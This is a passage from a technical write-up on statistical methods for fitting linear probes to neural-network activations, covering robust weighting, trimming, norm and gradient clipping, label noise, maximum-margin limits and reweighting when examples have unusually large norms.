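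Their estimator limits the product of error and distance, so it reduces the pull of a distant example only when the probe fits it badly. It replaces the error $t_i - p_i$ by

$$\text{clip}\left(t_i - p_i - k_i,\ \pm \frac{b}{\sqrt{x_i^\top B^{-1} x_i}}\right),$$

where the matrix $B$ sets the scale in each direction and $k_i$ corrects the bias. To see why the correction matters, take an activation whose true probability of being positive is 0.1, and limit the error to 0.3. A positive label, which has an error of 0.9, now counts as 0.3, while a negative one still counts as −0.1. The average error is then −0.06 instead of 0, which pushes the prediction towards a probability even lower than 0.1. There is also a lower limit on $b$, because $b^2$ must be at least the number of weights. A probe with 4,096 coordinates and an offset needs $b$ to be at least 64.

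Mallows weights discard a lot of information when a long example is correct. Suppose a least-squares fit with a single weight has 99 examples at distance 1 and one at distance 10, all equally noisy. The distant example contributes as much information as 100 ordinary ones. Giving it a weight of 0.1 reduces efficiency to about 60%, and removing it reduces efficiency to about 50%. *Optimally Bounded Score Functions for Generalized Linear Models* (Stefanski, Carroll and Ruppert, 1985) calls this kind of weighting pessimistic because it responds to an example's potential influence, even when its actual influence is small.

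In *Robust Inference with Binary Data*, Victoria-Feser (2002) used simulations to compare ordinary logistic regression with three robust estimators, each tuned to 85% efficiency: a Huber-type estimator, a Mallows-type estimator and the one by Künsch and colleagues. The data had two Gaussian variables and samples of 25, 50 or 100. To create distant examples, Victoria-Feser set one variable to 10 in up to 5% of cases. Ordinary logistic regression could become biased with 1% of such cases, while the Mallows-type estimator was the most resistant overall and withstood at least 3%. With 100 observations and one of the two parameter settings, it was the only estimator whose coefficient for the altered variable stayed unbiased. The result applies directly to high-norm examples, but the simulations used only two dimensions and had more observations than weights.

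The weights can also help with diagnosis. Stefanski and colleagues fitted a bounded-influence model to data on 150 elderly Americans, 24 of whom received food stamps. The four people it downweighted were the recipients with the highest incomes. Replacing income with its logarithm removed most of that effect but moved the problem to the low end of the range, where the non-recipient with the lowest income received a weight of only 0.21.

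### Measuring distance when dimensions outnumber examples

Croux and Haesbroeck bounded the influence of their estimator by adding weights based on the robust Mahalanobis distance,

$$D(x) = \sqrt{(x - m)^\top S^{-1} (x - m)},$$

where $m$ is a robust centre and $S$ a robust covariance matrix. The distance takes into account that activations vary more in some directions than in others. The R software obtains $m$ and $S$ from the minimum covariance determinant, a method that searches for the subset of examples whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant.

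A typical probe has too few examples for this. With 1,000 examples and 4,096 coordinates, any subset of 500 spans at most 499 directions around its mean. The covariance matrix of every such subset therefore has a determinant of zero and no inverse, so the search can't choose between subsets. Replacing the inverse with a pseudo-inverse, which ignores directions with no variance, doesn't help. If the 1,000 activations are in general position, they all have the same squared distance from the mean, 998.

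The simplest of three practical substitutes is the Euclidean distance from a robust centre, such as the median of each coordinate. It needs no covariance matrix, and long examples still get large distances when they resemble one another. But it weights all directions equally, so a single outlier dimension can dominate it unless the activations are standardised first.

Ridge leverage, $x_i^\top (N + \lambda I)^{-1} x_i$, depends on an example's direction as well as its norm. It ranks examples by norm when $\lambda$ is very large and is close to 1 for all of them when $\lambda$ is very small, so it is informative only at intermediate values. Like ordinary leverage, it can miss a cluster of similar large-norm examples.

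The third substitute is a Mahalanobis distance within the first few principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most. Bianco and colleagues describe earlier work by Park and Konishi that uses this distance to weight a penalised logistic regression. Long examples affect which components are chosen. In the worked example, the example at (0, 300) gives the second coordinate a variance of about 450, against 5 for the concept coordinate, so the first component points towards the long example. That example is then easy to detect, provided the covariance within the subspace is estimated robustly. But long examples in many different directions could use up the available components, and the distance would not reveal any outside them.

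Any of these distances can go into the weighting rule that Venter and de la Rey, in *Detecting outliers using weights in logistic regression*, take from earlier work by Rousseeuw and Christmann:

$$\omega_i = \frac{M}{\max(D_i^2, M)},$$

where $M$ is the 75th percentile of the squared distances. With Euclidean distance, the example at (0, 300) gets a weight of about 0.0001. A quarter of the examples lose some weight even when the data are clean.

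### Trimming by norm and by loss

Trimming by norm is a Mallows-type estimator with weights of 0 and 1. In the worked example, it removes the error completely because only the long example has a norm above 10. Trimming does little harm on clean data with many dimensions. For example, Gaussian activations with 4,096 equally variable coordinates have norms that differ by only about 1%, and these differences are almost unrelated to the concept, so dropping the longest 1% of examples is much like dropping a random 1%.

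Dropping the longest examples does more harm when one class has longer activations than the other. Suppose two classes of equal size have centres at (4, 3) and (0, 3) and a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate. The true difference in means points along the first axis, but the centres have norms of 5 and 3. Dropping the longest 10% of all examples removes about 20% of the first class and almost none of the second. This moves the first class's mean towards the origin and tilts the estimated direction by about 3 degrees. Dropping the longest 10% of each class reduces the tilt to about 1 degree, and dropping the examples farthest from their own class's centre eliminates it.

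That last rule suits the difference in means, but it doesn't suit logistic regression because it uses the labels. It drops class B examples that lie far from the centre of class B, including those that lie among class A. The remaining data are easier to separate, so the fitted weight vector is too long. A rule that doesn't use the labels is safer for logistic regression.

Trimming by loss chooses the weights and the subset together. Least trimmed squares, the best-known version, looks for the $g$ examples that give the smallest sum of squared residuals. The algorithm fits a small random subset, computes the residuals of all the examples, keeps the $g$ examples with the smallest squared residuals, refits, and repeats until the subset stops changing. Each round lowers the sum or leaves it the same. Random starts are important because, if the first fit in the worked example included the long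 example at (300, 300), its residual of −0.22 would be too small for trimming to remove it. A random subset of three examples leaves it out 98.5% of the time.

Venter and de la Rey tried the same approach with the logistic loss and found that it usually selected separable data. The examples with the largest losses are often the only ones where the classes overlap, and without them logistic regression has no finite solution. Künsch and colleagues describe two standard test datasets that are almost separable once the outliers are removed. Venter and de la Rey therefore gave suspect examples a lower weight instead of removing them. In simulations with two variables, a weight of 0.01 performed very poorly because the remaining data were usually separable. They considered 0.2 a reasonable compromise. This weight performed better than the alternatives when there were many outliers but had a larger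 error when there were few or none. These results apply to high-norm examples only by analogy, since the simulated outliers had unexpected labels and mostly ordinary positions.

Lecué and Lerasle object more generally to removing data before the fit. If the data are naturally heavy-tailed, the extreme values are part of what the estimator should measure, and removing them can bias it. Whether an example is harmful also depends on the loss and the quantity of interest, so a filter based on neither may remove the wrong examples.

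### Norm clipping

Norm clipping replaces each activation by

$$\tilde{x}_i = x_i \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\|x_i\|}\right).$$

Clipping keeps every example and its direction. In the worked example, clipping at $\tau = 10$ moves the long example from (0, 300) to (0, 10) and leaves the others unchanged, since their norms are nearly all below 6. The mean of class A becomes (1.98, 0.1), and the difference in means becomes (3.98, 0.1). The tilt falls from 37 degrees to 1.4 degrees.

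The error that remains after clipping depends on the share of long examples. If a share $\varepsilon$ of class A all point the same way, they can contribute at most $\varepsilon\tau$ to the class mean. If 3% of the class were at (0, 10) after clipping, the tilt would be about 4 degrees, and collecting more data with the same share would not reduce it. Clipping distorts the direction less than trimming when one class has longer activations. In the example with centres at (4, 3) and (0, 3), clipping at the same threshold tilts the difference in means by about 1 degree, compared with 3 degrees for trimming.

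Clipping can make the direction worse for least squares and logistic regression. A tiny weight on the second coordinate is enough to fit the long example at (0, 300), but after clipping moves it to (0, 10), the weight has to be much larger. The tilt rises from 0.5 to 4.8 degrees for least squares and from 0.4 to about 3.5 degrees for logistic regression. However, clipping helps both fits where they were badly wrong, as the table further down shows.

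Norms depend on the origin. If all activations share a large mean, a threshold on the raw norm mainly selects those that extend far along that mean, so it makes more sense to subtract a robust centre before clipping. If $\tau$ is below the smallest activation norm, clipping rescales every activation to the same norm, which is row normalisation. How accurate probes are with row normalisation on real activations is a separate empirical question.

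### Clipping each example's gradient

Training with differential privacy, a guarantee that the result barely depends on any one person's data, uses a related method. Before averaging, the algorithm scales down each example's gradient $g_i$ to a maximum norm $C$:

$$g_i \leftarrow g_i \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\|g_i\|}\right).$$

The algorithm then adds random noise, which an ordinary probe doesn't need.

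For a linear model, this is the same as changing the loss. If an example has loss $\ell(s)$ at score $s = w \cdot x$ (with a constant 1 in $x$ for the offset), its gradient is $\ell'(s)\,x$. Its norm exceeds $C$ exactly when $|\ell'(s)|$ exceeds $C/\|x\|$, so clipping gives

$$\text{clip}\left(\ell'(s),\ \pm\frac{C}{\|x\|}\right) x.$$

Now define a new loss $h_x$ whose slope is the clipped slope:

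$$h_x'(s) = \text{clip}\left(\ell'(s),\ \pm\frac{C}{\|x\|}\right).$$

The slope of a convex loss never decreases as the score rises, and clipping the slope at a minimum and a maximum preserves this. So $h_x$ is also convex, and its gradient is the clipped gradient. Gradient descent with clipping therefore minimises the sum of the losses $h_{x_i}(w \cdot x_i)$. *Evading Curse of Dimensionality in Unconstrained Private GLMs via Private Gradient Descent* (Song, Steinke and colleagues, 2020) proves this for convex losses in general, including those with corners.

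*Private Gradient Descent for Linear Regression* (2024) notes that gradient clipping in least squares gives Huber's loss with a separate threshold for each example, $C/\|x_i\|$. Unlike a fixed threshold, this one shrinks as the example's norm grows. The paper contrasts this loss with an estimator that uses a fixed threshold and multiplies the loss by $\min(1, 2/\|x\|^2)$, a Mallows-type weight that reduces a large-norm example's influence even when the fit is good. Gradient clipping reduces that influence only when the error exceeds the threshold, like the estimator by Künsch and colleagues but without the bias correction.

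In logistic regression, clipping at $C = 10$ has no effect on examples with a norm below 10, because their gradients are never that large. For a positive example of norm 300, the loss falls linearly with a slope of 1/30 until the score reaches 3.4, then follows the usual logistic curve.

The table compares the two kinds of clipping on the worked example. The least-squares loss is half the squared error. Angles are measured from the true axis. Trimming the long example would give 0° in every row.

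| Long example | Fit | No remedy | Norm clipped at 10 | Gradient clipped at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 300) | Difference in means | 37° | 1.4° | – |
| (0, 300) | Least squares | 0.5° | 4.8° | 0.5° |
| (0, 300) | Logistic regression | 0.4° | about 3.5° | 0.4° |
| (300, 300) | Difference in means | 23° | 1.0° | – |
| (300, 300) | Least squares | 45° | 7° | 5° |
| (−500, 0) | Least squares, logistic regression | 180° | 0° | 0° |

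Gradient clipping also helps when training stops early or the ridge penalty is heavy. With the long example at (0, 300), clipping at 10 reduces its first gradient from 150 to 10. The first step of logistic regression is then 2.9 degrees off instead of 37, and the fitted direction approaches that of the first step as the penalty grows. With a ridge penalty $\lambda\|w\|^2$ that includes the offset, removing any one example moves the weights by at most $C/(2\lambda)$, but their direction can still change a lot if the weight vector is short.

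Song and colleagues show that a clipping threshold can be too low. They construct a logistic regression problem with gradients of norm up to 1, in which any threshold below 1/4 leaves an excess loss that does not shrink as the dataset grows. The equivalence holds only when the model gives each example a single score. They prove that, for a softmax classifier with three or more classes, the clipped gradients are not the gradient of any single well-behaved loss.

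Most neural-network training instead clips the gradient of the whole batch. This shortens the step without changing its direction, so each example's relative influence on the step stays the same. When the batch is the full dataset, the first step in the worked example is 37 degrees off with or without clipping, and training with suitable step sizes reaches the same minimum either way.

Clipping each batch's average gradient gives some protection when batches are small. Suppose the 200 examples are divided into ten batches of 20 and the weights start at zero. The average gradient has a norm of about 1 in an ordinary batch, but in the batch with the long example it has a norm of 7.6 and points 83 degrees off the axis. Clipping every batch to norm 1 leaves that angle unchanged, but the sum of the ten steps, all computed at zero weights, is about 6 degrees off the axis, compared with 37 without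 clipping. The benefit depends on the batch size, and clipping also shrinks the gradients of the 19 ordinary examples in the same batch as the long one. *Can gradient clipping mitigate label noise?* (Menon, Rawat and colleagues, 2020) notes that batch clipping is equivalent to a simple change of loss only when each batch has one example.

### Label noise and the limits of convex losses

Limiting each example's influence does not always protect a convex loss from wrong labels. Long and Servedio (2021), in *The perils of being unhinged*, restate a theorem they proved in 2010. It covers any smooth convex loss that decreases towards zero as the score moves further onto the correct side. For each such loss and any rate of random label flips between 0 and 50%, there is a separable dataset with only three distinct points on which the minimiser fitted to the flipped labels is wrong on half of the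 clean data. Menon and colleagues apply the theorem to the logistic loss with a capped slope, which meets its conditions.

The version of the dataset that Menon and colleagues use shows how this happens and why the norms are essential. It has points at (1, 0), (5/120, 25/120) and (5/120, −5/120), together with their mirror images, which have the opposite label. The three pairs have norms of about 1, 0.21 and 0.06, and they hold a quarter, a quarter and half of the data. With 45% of the labels flipped, the ideal logistic score for every positive point is only 0.2. The long points reach it with a weight of 0.2 on the first coordinate, and their loss rises quickly if that weight grows. The short points would need far larger weights but have little influence on the fit. The weights that minimize the average loss are approximately (0.22, 0.51), which misclassify the shortest points, half of the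 data.

Scaling all the points to unit length before the fit changes the solution to about (0.29, 0.07), which classifies every point correctly. This failure therefore comes from the combination of wrong labels and unequal norms, though equal norms may not prevent every failure of this kind.

In 2015, van Rooyen and colleagues responded to the theorem by dropping the requirement that the loss stay above zero. They proposed the "unhinged" loss, $1 - y\,(w \cdot x)$, and proved that random label flips do not change its minimiser when the length of the weights is limited. Long and Servedio point out that this minimiser is proportional to the average of $y_i x_i$, which for balanced classes is the difference in means. Flipping a share $\eta$ of the labels at random multiplies that average by $1 - 2\eta$, so its direction stays the same.

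Long and Servedio object that the direction can be bad even without label noise. They give a separable dataset in which half of the examples are short and the other half have norm 1. The long examples determine the average, and all the short ones end up on the wrong side. Row normalisation only partly helps here, reducing the error from 50% to 25% when the short examples are at (0.05, −0.10). So a difference in means can be perfectly robust to random label flips and still be very sensitive to norms. Long and Servedio add that the unhinged loss has given reasonable accuracy on natural data.

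The other reply was to give up convexity. *A more robust boosting algorithm* (2009) attributes the failure to mislabelled examples far from the boundary, which keep a large weight under a convex loss, and proposes a loss that levels off. *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014) reports experiments in support of an earlier algorithm of this kind. Menon and colleagues modify the logistic loss so that it becomes linear in the predicted probability, instead of in the score, once the probability of the given label falls below $1/\tau$:

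$$\ell(p) = \begin{cases} -\log p & \text{if } p \ge 1/\tau, \\ -\tau p + \log \tau + 1 & \text{if } p < 1/\tau. \end{cases}$$

The loss cannot exceed $\log\tau + 1$. Training with this loss often gave near-perfect accuracy on samples from Long and Servedio's dataset with 45% of the labels flipped, while the logistic loss and its capped version did badly.

Menon and colleagues also tested long examples directly, though in one dimension. They added 50 outliers at a distance of about 200 on the wrong side to 10,000 separable examples at a distance of about 1. The two groups then pull equally hard at zero weight, since 50 × 200 = 10,000 × 1. The best weight under the logistic loss fell from infinity to zero, and the capped version did no better, because its cap did not depend on an example's norm. The modified loss was largely unaffected. They prove that an outlier's pull under this loss vanishes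 as its norm grows, unless the outlier is perpendicular to the weights. The Bianco-Yohai estimator has the same exception.

The modified loss lowered accuracy on clean data by less than one percentage point in their tests on three image datasets, which trained whole networks instead of probes. Accuracy fell from 98.7% to 98.5% on MNIST, from 92.4% to 91.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 66.6% to 66.2% on CIFAR-100. Clipping the batch gradient at 0.1 gave 98.6%, 88.3% and 28.8%. With 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels flipped, accuracy was 61.4% with the ordinary loss, 56.7% with batch clipping and 83.6% with the modified loss.

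## When the classes are perfectly separable: what reweighting and ridge penalties can change

Most of the calculations so far assumed that the training examples' gradients sum to zero at some finite set of weights. Logistic regression has no such point when the training data are separable, meaning that some hyperplane classifies them without error. If a probe classifies every training example correctly, doubling its weights lowers the loss on every example, so the weights keep growing as long as training continues. Their direction is then what matters, and reweighting the examples affects it much less than one might expect.

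### How often probe data are separable

The 148 concepts that *Probing the Probes* found to be perfectly separable were visual. The probes used activations of ResNet50, an image classifier, with 50 positive and 50 negative images per concept. The probes' average accuracy on new images was only 81%.

Perfect separation on so few examples is weak evidence that the activations encode the concept. If the activations are linearly independent, as they typically are when there are more coordinates than examples, the equations $w \cdot x_i = y_i$ have a solution for any labels, even random ones.

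Results for language models are similar. Gao and colleagues fitted linear classifiers with very weak penalties to six datasets at 28 layers each, and reached zero training errors in 152 of the 168 cases. Some of the fits stopped before converging, so the number of separable cases may be higher.

If the probe has no offset, norms do not affect whether the data are separable, because multiplying an activation by a positive number does not change the sign of its score. But many directions separate the data, and norms strongly affect which one fitting produces.

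### The maximum-margin limit

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out where the growing weights point. They study gradient descent on the unpenalised logistic loss, without an offset. For any separable dataset, any starting point and any small enough step size, the weights after $t$ steps are

$$w(t) = \hat{w} \log t + \rho(t),$$

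where $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost all datasets and $\hat{w}$ solves

$$\min_w \|w\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\, w \cdot x_i \ge 1 \ \text{for all } i.$$

The solution is the maximum-margin separator, the separating hyperplane whose distance to the nearest training example is largest. A support vector machine that allows no training errors has the same solution.

The result holds because an example with a large score $s$ on the correct side has a loss of about $e^{-s}$. As the weights grow, all the scores grow in proportion, so the examples with the lowest scores come to contribute exponentially more to the gradient than the others. These examples, the support vectors, determine the final direction of the weights.

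The probe converges slowly to its limiting direction. After $t$ steps, the loss has fallen roughly as $1/t$, but the distance to that direction has fallen only as $1/\log t$, so a probe with almost no training loss can still be far from the maximum-margin direction. The number of steps is also hard to interpret without knowing the optimiser. *Implicit bias of any algorithm* (2020) cites a later proof that the distance falls as $1/t$ with more aggressive step sizes. Adam, which adapts the step size for each coordinate, generally has a different limit.

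As a ridge penalty shrinks towards zero, the fitted direction approaches the same maximum-margin direction, so using a very weak penalty does not avoid this limit. If the offset enters as an extra coordinate equal to 1, the limit minimises $\|w\|^2 + b^2$, which can give a slightly different direction from a standard support vector machine.

### Two examples of unequal norm

To see how far the fits can differ, suppose the positive class has a short example at (1, 1) and a long one at (10, −10), the negative class has examples at (−1, −1) and (−10, 10), and the probe has no offset.

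The mean of the positive class is (5.5, −4.5), so the difference in means points along (11, −9), only 6 degrees from the long example. The maximum-margin direction has to satisfy

$$w_1 + w_2 \ge 1, \qquad 10 w_1 - 10 w_2 \ge 1.$$

The shortest weight vector that does so is (0.55, 0.45), which meets both conditions exactly. Its direction is 6 degrees from the short example and 79 degrees from the difference in means. This direction and the difference in means both classify all four examples correctly, so their training accuracy is the same.

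Row normalisation removes the disagreement. The positive examples become (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), and both fits point along (1, 0).

The reversal is not peculiar to two dimensions. If the vectors $y_i x_i$ are all at right angles to one another, the maximum-margin solution is

$$\hat{w} = \sum_i \frac{y_i x_i}{\|x_i\|^2}.$$

If the training examples are at right angles to each other, each contributes a vector of length $1/\|x_i\|$ to the maximum-margin weights, and least squares without a ridge penalty gives the same weights. An example's contribution to the difference in means is instead proportional to $\|x_i\|$. An activation ten times as long as usual therefore contributes a tenth as much to the maximum-margin weights and ten times as much to the difference in means. Random vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles, but real activations often share a large mean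 or a few dominant directions, so this result is only a rough guide for them.

Logistic regression moves from one extreme to the other during training. As in the earlier worked example, the first step follows the difference in means, and then the long example's influence fades before that of the others. The table gives the direction of the weights, measured from (1, 0). Training time is the step size times the number of steps, assuming very small steps on the average loss.

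| Training time | Direction of the logistic weights |
|---|---|
| first step | 39° towards the long example |
| 0.1 | 32° towards the long example |
| 1 | 1° towards the long example |
| 10 | 27° towards the short example |
| 100 | 34° towards the short example |
| 10,000 | 36° towards the short example |
| limit | 39° towards the short example |

With a step size of 0.01, the row for 10,000 takes a million steps. Whether high-norm examples dominate a logistic probe therefore depends on when training stopped. Two researchers with the same data and loss can get directions that lean opposite ways if they stop at different times.

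### Why example weights fade

Multiplying the long example's loss by a small factor does not change the separator that training approaches in the limit. In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) explain that a weight of 3 has the same effect as including an example three times, and copies of an example do not move the maximum-margin separator.

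The exponential tail of the loss explains the same result for fractional weights. For an example with weight $q$ and a large score $s$,

$$q\, e^{-s} = e^{-(s - \log q)}.$$

A weight of 0.1 therefore has the same effect as adding 2.3 to the example's score. This shift matters when scores are around 3, but not when they have grown to 300.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, first showed this in experiments with whole networks. They trained a network to tell cats from dogs, with class weights between 256:1 and 1:256. The weights strongly affected predictions early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data the effect had vanished. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on a test image. Models with the same class weights but different random starting points agreed slightly less, at 78%. The pattern also held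 for a language model that detected paraphrases, though its predictions took over 100 passes to settle, compared with the usual three or four.

These experiments weighted classes instead of long activations, but the theory that followed covers any set of positive weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, prove that bounded positive weights change how fast a linear classifier converges but not its limiting direction. Their bound on the remaining distance to that direction is smallest when the weights are concentrated on the support vectors, in proportion to their coefficients in the maximum-margin solution. In the two-point example, this gives the short example 99% of the weight. Reducing the weight of the long example therefore brings the fit closer to a direction that already favours the short one.

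Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, extend the result to example weights that change during training, provided they settle at positive values. They also cover least squares. Every gradient step is a weighted sum of training activations, so the probe's weights stay in the space those activations span. If the activations are linearly independent, that space contains exactly one solution that fits all the labels, and any reweighting that drives the training error to zero must reach it. In a demonstration with six images and 784 coordinates, ordinary training, fixed example weights and example weights that adapted to the losses all converged to the same solution. *Contextures* (2025) restates the conclusion for models with more dimensions than examples, where reweighted and unweighted training produce solutions too similar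 for one to improve on the other.

The proofs don't cover a weight of zero, and trimming can have a lasting effect on separable data where downweighting does not. Dropping an example removes its constraint, which changes the limit if the example is a support vector. In the two-point example, a weight of 0.001 on the long pair leaves the limit at 39 degrees, while removing the pair moves it to 45 degrees, exactly along the short example. Similarly, Byrd and Lipton found that leaving out part of one class changed the network's predictions, and reweighting the loss did not undo the change.

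### Ridge penalties, early stopping and other losses

Reweighting matters again if something, such as a ridge penalty, stops the scores from growing without limit. Byrd and Lipton found that a ridge penalty restored part of the effect of class weights. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not, because it does not penalise large model weights. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) also reports that the effect of reweighting faded on separable data, but that it lasted on some data that were not separable.

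The table shows how adding a ridge penalty $\lambda\|w\|^2$ to the summed logistic loss changes the direction in the two-point example. The inverse-norm weights are 1 for the short pair and 0.1 for the long pair.

| Ridge penalty $\lambda$ | Equal weights | Inverse-norm weights | Row normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| very large | 39° towards long | 0° | 0° |
| 100 | 37° towards long | 1° towards short | 0° |
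| 10 | 21° towards long | 10° towards short | 0° |
| 1 | 15° towards short | 27° towards short | 0° |
| 0.01 | 34° towards short | 37° towards short | 0° |
| close to zero | 39° towards short | 39° towards short | 0° |

Inverse-norm weights turn the direction by 38 degrees when the penalty is 100, but by only 3 degrees when it is 0.01. At a penalty of 1 they make the imbalance worse, because the fit already leans towards the short example.

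The same penalty also limits a short example's score much more than a long one's. When the vectors $y_i x_i$ are at right angles to each other, each example's score depends only on $\|x_i\|^2/\lambda$. With a penalty of 1, the short example's score is 0.7 and the long example's is 3.9.

Zhai and colleagues show that for reweighting to change the predictions, the penalty must be strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data. For wide networks with squared loss, if the penalised model's training loss is below $\epsilon$, its predictions differ from those of the unpenalised, unweighted model by at most the order of $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. A reweighted probe with almost no training loss is therefore probably close to the unweighted one, whatever weights were used.

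Byrd and Lipton object that the ridge penalty is an awkward way to control how much the example weights matter, because the reasons for choosing those weights don't indicate how large the penalty should be. Early stopping has the same drawback.

Wang and colleagues instead change the loss. Beyond some threshold, their loss falls as $1/s^\alpha$, up to a constant shift in the score, instead of exponentially. A weight $q$ then acts like multiplying the score by $q^{-1/\alpha}$, and this effect does not fade as the scores grow. They prove that gradient descent converges to the unit vector $v$ that separates the data and minimises

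$$\sum_i \frac{q_i}{(y_i\, v \cdot x_i)^\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha = 1$ and equal weights, the two-point example gives a direction 20 degrees towards the short example. Inverse-norm weights increase this to 33 degrees, which makes the two examples less balanced. Balancing them requires ten times as much weight on the long example. Weights designed to protect a difference in means can therefore make the direction worse when the probe is fitted by a different method.

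Wang and colleagues designed the loss for unbalanced classes. In their theoretical model, one class has $\tau$ times as many examples as the other. Under their assumptions, weighting the smaller class by about $\tau^3$ makes the error approach zero as the data grow, while the maximum-margin separator still has an error of at least 1/8. In their experiments with neural networks, the reweighted loss improved test accuracy by up to 9% over reweighted cross-entropy. They did not test activations of unequal norm, so their results support using the loss for high-norm examples only by analogy.

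### Inverse norm, inverse leverage and balance

Dividing an example's weight by its norm may look the same as dividing its activation by its norm, but the two operations give different fits. With $s_i = y_i\, w \cdot x_i$, the example's pull on the logistic weights is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{s_i}} \cdot \frac{y_i x_i}{\|x_i\|} \quad \text{(inverse-norm weight)}, \qquad \frac{1}{1 + e^{s_i/\|x_i\|}} \cdot \frac{y_i x_i}{\|x_i\|} \quad \text{(row normalisation)}.$$

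The expressions agree at zero weights but differ as the weights move away from zero. For an example of norm 100 with a raw score of 10, inverse-norm weighting gives an error of about 0.00005, so the example contributes almost nothing to the gradient. Row normalisation reduces the score to 0.1 and gives an error of 0.475, so the example still contributes almost as much as it did at zero weights.

The limits differ too. Inverse-norm weights leave the maximum-margin constraints alone, while row normalisation changes them to

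$$y_i\, w \cdot x_i \ge \|x_i\|.$$

A longer example then needs a proportionally higher score, and the fit maximises the smallest cosine similarity between $w$ and the vectors $y_i x_i$. For least squares, weighting the squared error by $1/\|x_i\|^2$ gives

$$\frac{(y_i - w \cdot x_i)^2}{\|x_i\|^2} = \left(\frac{y_i}{\|x_i\|} - w \cdot \frac{x_i}{\|x_i\|}\right)^2.$$

This is row normalisation with the target shrunk as well, so the target score for an example with a large norm is tiny. Row normalisation alone keeps the target at ±1. For the difference in means, the two operations are the same apart from a scale factor for each class.

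Without an offset, a probe fitted to row-normalised activations classifies raw and normalised activations identically. With an offset $b$, its rule is equivalent to $w \cdot x + b\|x\| > 0$ on raw activations, so the threshold depends on the norm and new activations need the same normalisation.

For most probes, every leverage is 1 unless the leverage formula includes a ridge penalty, so inverse-leverage weights have no effect without one. With a large enough penalty, the weights become proportional to $1/\|x_i\|^2$. In the two-point example, a difference in means with those weights points along (1.1, 0.9), which is exactly the maximum-margin direction and leans towards the short example.

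Class balancing gives each class the same total weight. It does not affect the difference in means, because each class mean is already an average over that class's own examples. Group balancing gives the same total weight to each group within the data, such as each topic or text source. With $K$ groups, an example in a group of size $n_k$ gets the weight $1/(K n_k)$. This changes the class means and can directly counteract the remedies for high-norm examples.

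### Outliers and rare groups

A small cluster of long activations might be an artefact of token position, or it might be the only evidence of how the concept appears in code or in another language. Methods for handling outliers reduce the weight of such a cluster, while methods for rare groups increase it. In the earlier worked example, the long activation at (0, 300) tilts the difference in means by 37 degrees. Treating it as its own group, with half the weight of class A, would increase the tilt to 89 degrees.

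The same conflict arises for methods that work without group labels, because they select examples by their loss. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) trains on the reweighting of the data that gives the highest loss, within some limit. One common version minimises the average loss over the share of examples with the highest loss, assuming that a neglected group will be among them. Trimming by loss removes those same examples from training.

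In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) showed that outliers can badly harm DRO. They trained small networks to predict reoffending on COMPAS, which has 5,049 training examples. Two versions of DRO were unstable and less accurate than ordinary training, both on average and for the demographic group with the lowest accuracy. After Zhai and colleagues removed the 1,000 examples with the highest losses, in five rounds of 200, both versions became stable and accurate. Flipping 20% of the remaining labels made both versions unreliable again but only slightly affected ordinary training.

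DORO is meant to satisfy both aims. In each batch it drops the fraction $\epsilon$ of examples with the highest loss, as probable outliers, and applies DRO to the rest. This improved accuracy and stability over DRO on COMPAS and on datasets of face images and online comments. The user has to guess $\epsilon$. If the guess is too low, outliers remain and get extra weight, and if it is too high, the method may discard the rare group it was meant to protect.

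DORO only partly addresses high-norm examples, because it selects examples by loss rather than norm. It can remove a high-norm example that is far on the wrong side of the decision boundary. A correctly labeled high-norm example with a tiny loss already gets little weight from DRO. Such an example does the most damage to a difference in means, which has no loss-based weights to adjust.

In *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025) argue that the family of reweightings behind DORO can amplify outliers, and that contamination of the training data and later shifts in the test data need separate treatment. They measure shifts by how far examples move instead of how much the examples' weights change. For losses that depend on a linear score and have a bounded slope, such as logistic loss, protecting against these shifts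 amounts to penalizing the norm of the probe's weight vector. They handle outliers with a robust estimate of the average gradient. If the clean data have bounded covariance and an adversary replaces a share $\epsilon$ of the training data, the error in the objective is of order $\sqrt{\epsilon}$.

This guarantee covers activations with arbitrarily large norms, so it applies directly. But it requires on the order of $d/\epsilon$ examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. With $d = 4{,}096$ coordinates and a contamination rate of $\epsilon = 0.01$, that is about 400,000 examples, far more than most probes are trained on.

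For a typical probe, it may be more practical to compare each activation's norm with others from the same text source. An activation with an unusually large norm for its source is then suspect, but a source whose activations all have large norms is not downweighted. Rescaling each source to the same median norm before balancing would stop sources with large norms from dominating the class means. Both steps require a record of which source each example came from.

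### Alignment and noise in ridge logistic regression

A ridge penalty also affects how much the direction varies from one sample to another. Gao and colleagues analyse this in a model with $p$ coordinates and $n$ examples, where both numbers are large and their ratio $\delta = n/p$ is fixed. The activations are Gaussian with equal variance in every direction. A true direction $v$ and a signal strength $\kappa$ determine the probability of each label. The fitted weights, suitably scaled, split into two parts:

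$$\hat{w} = \alpha v + \text{noise at right angles to } v, \qquad \sigma = \|\text{noise}\|.$$

The alignment $\alpha$ and the noise $\sigma$ converge to fixed values, which solve a system of three equations that depends only on $\delta$, $\kappa$ and the ridge penalty. The cosine similarity between the probe and the true direction is then

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{\alpha^2 + \sigma^2}}.$$

If two probes are fitted on separate samples, their noise vectors are nearly at right angles to each other, and the predicted cosine between the probes is

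$$\frac{\alpha^2}{\alpha^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

If two probes fit on separate datasets have the same cosine with the true direction, their cosine with each other should be about the square of that value. For example, two probes that each have a cosine of 0.9 with the true direction should have a cosine of about 0.81 with each other. The formula does not apply to resamples that share examples, because their noise is partly the same. If each of two fits drops a random 20% of the data, about 80% of the examples in one are also in the other, so their cosine will overstate how well probes fit on separate datasets would agree.

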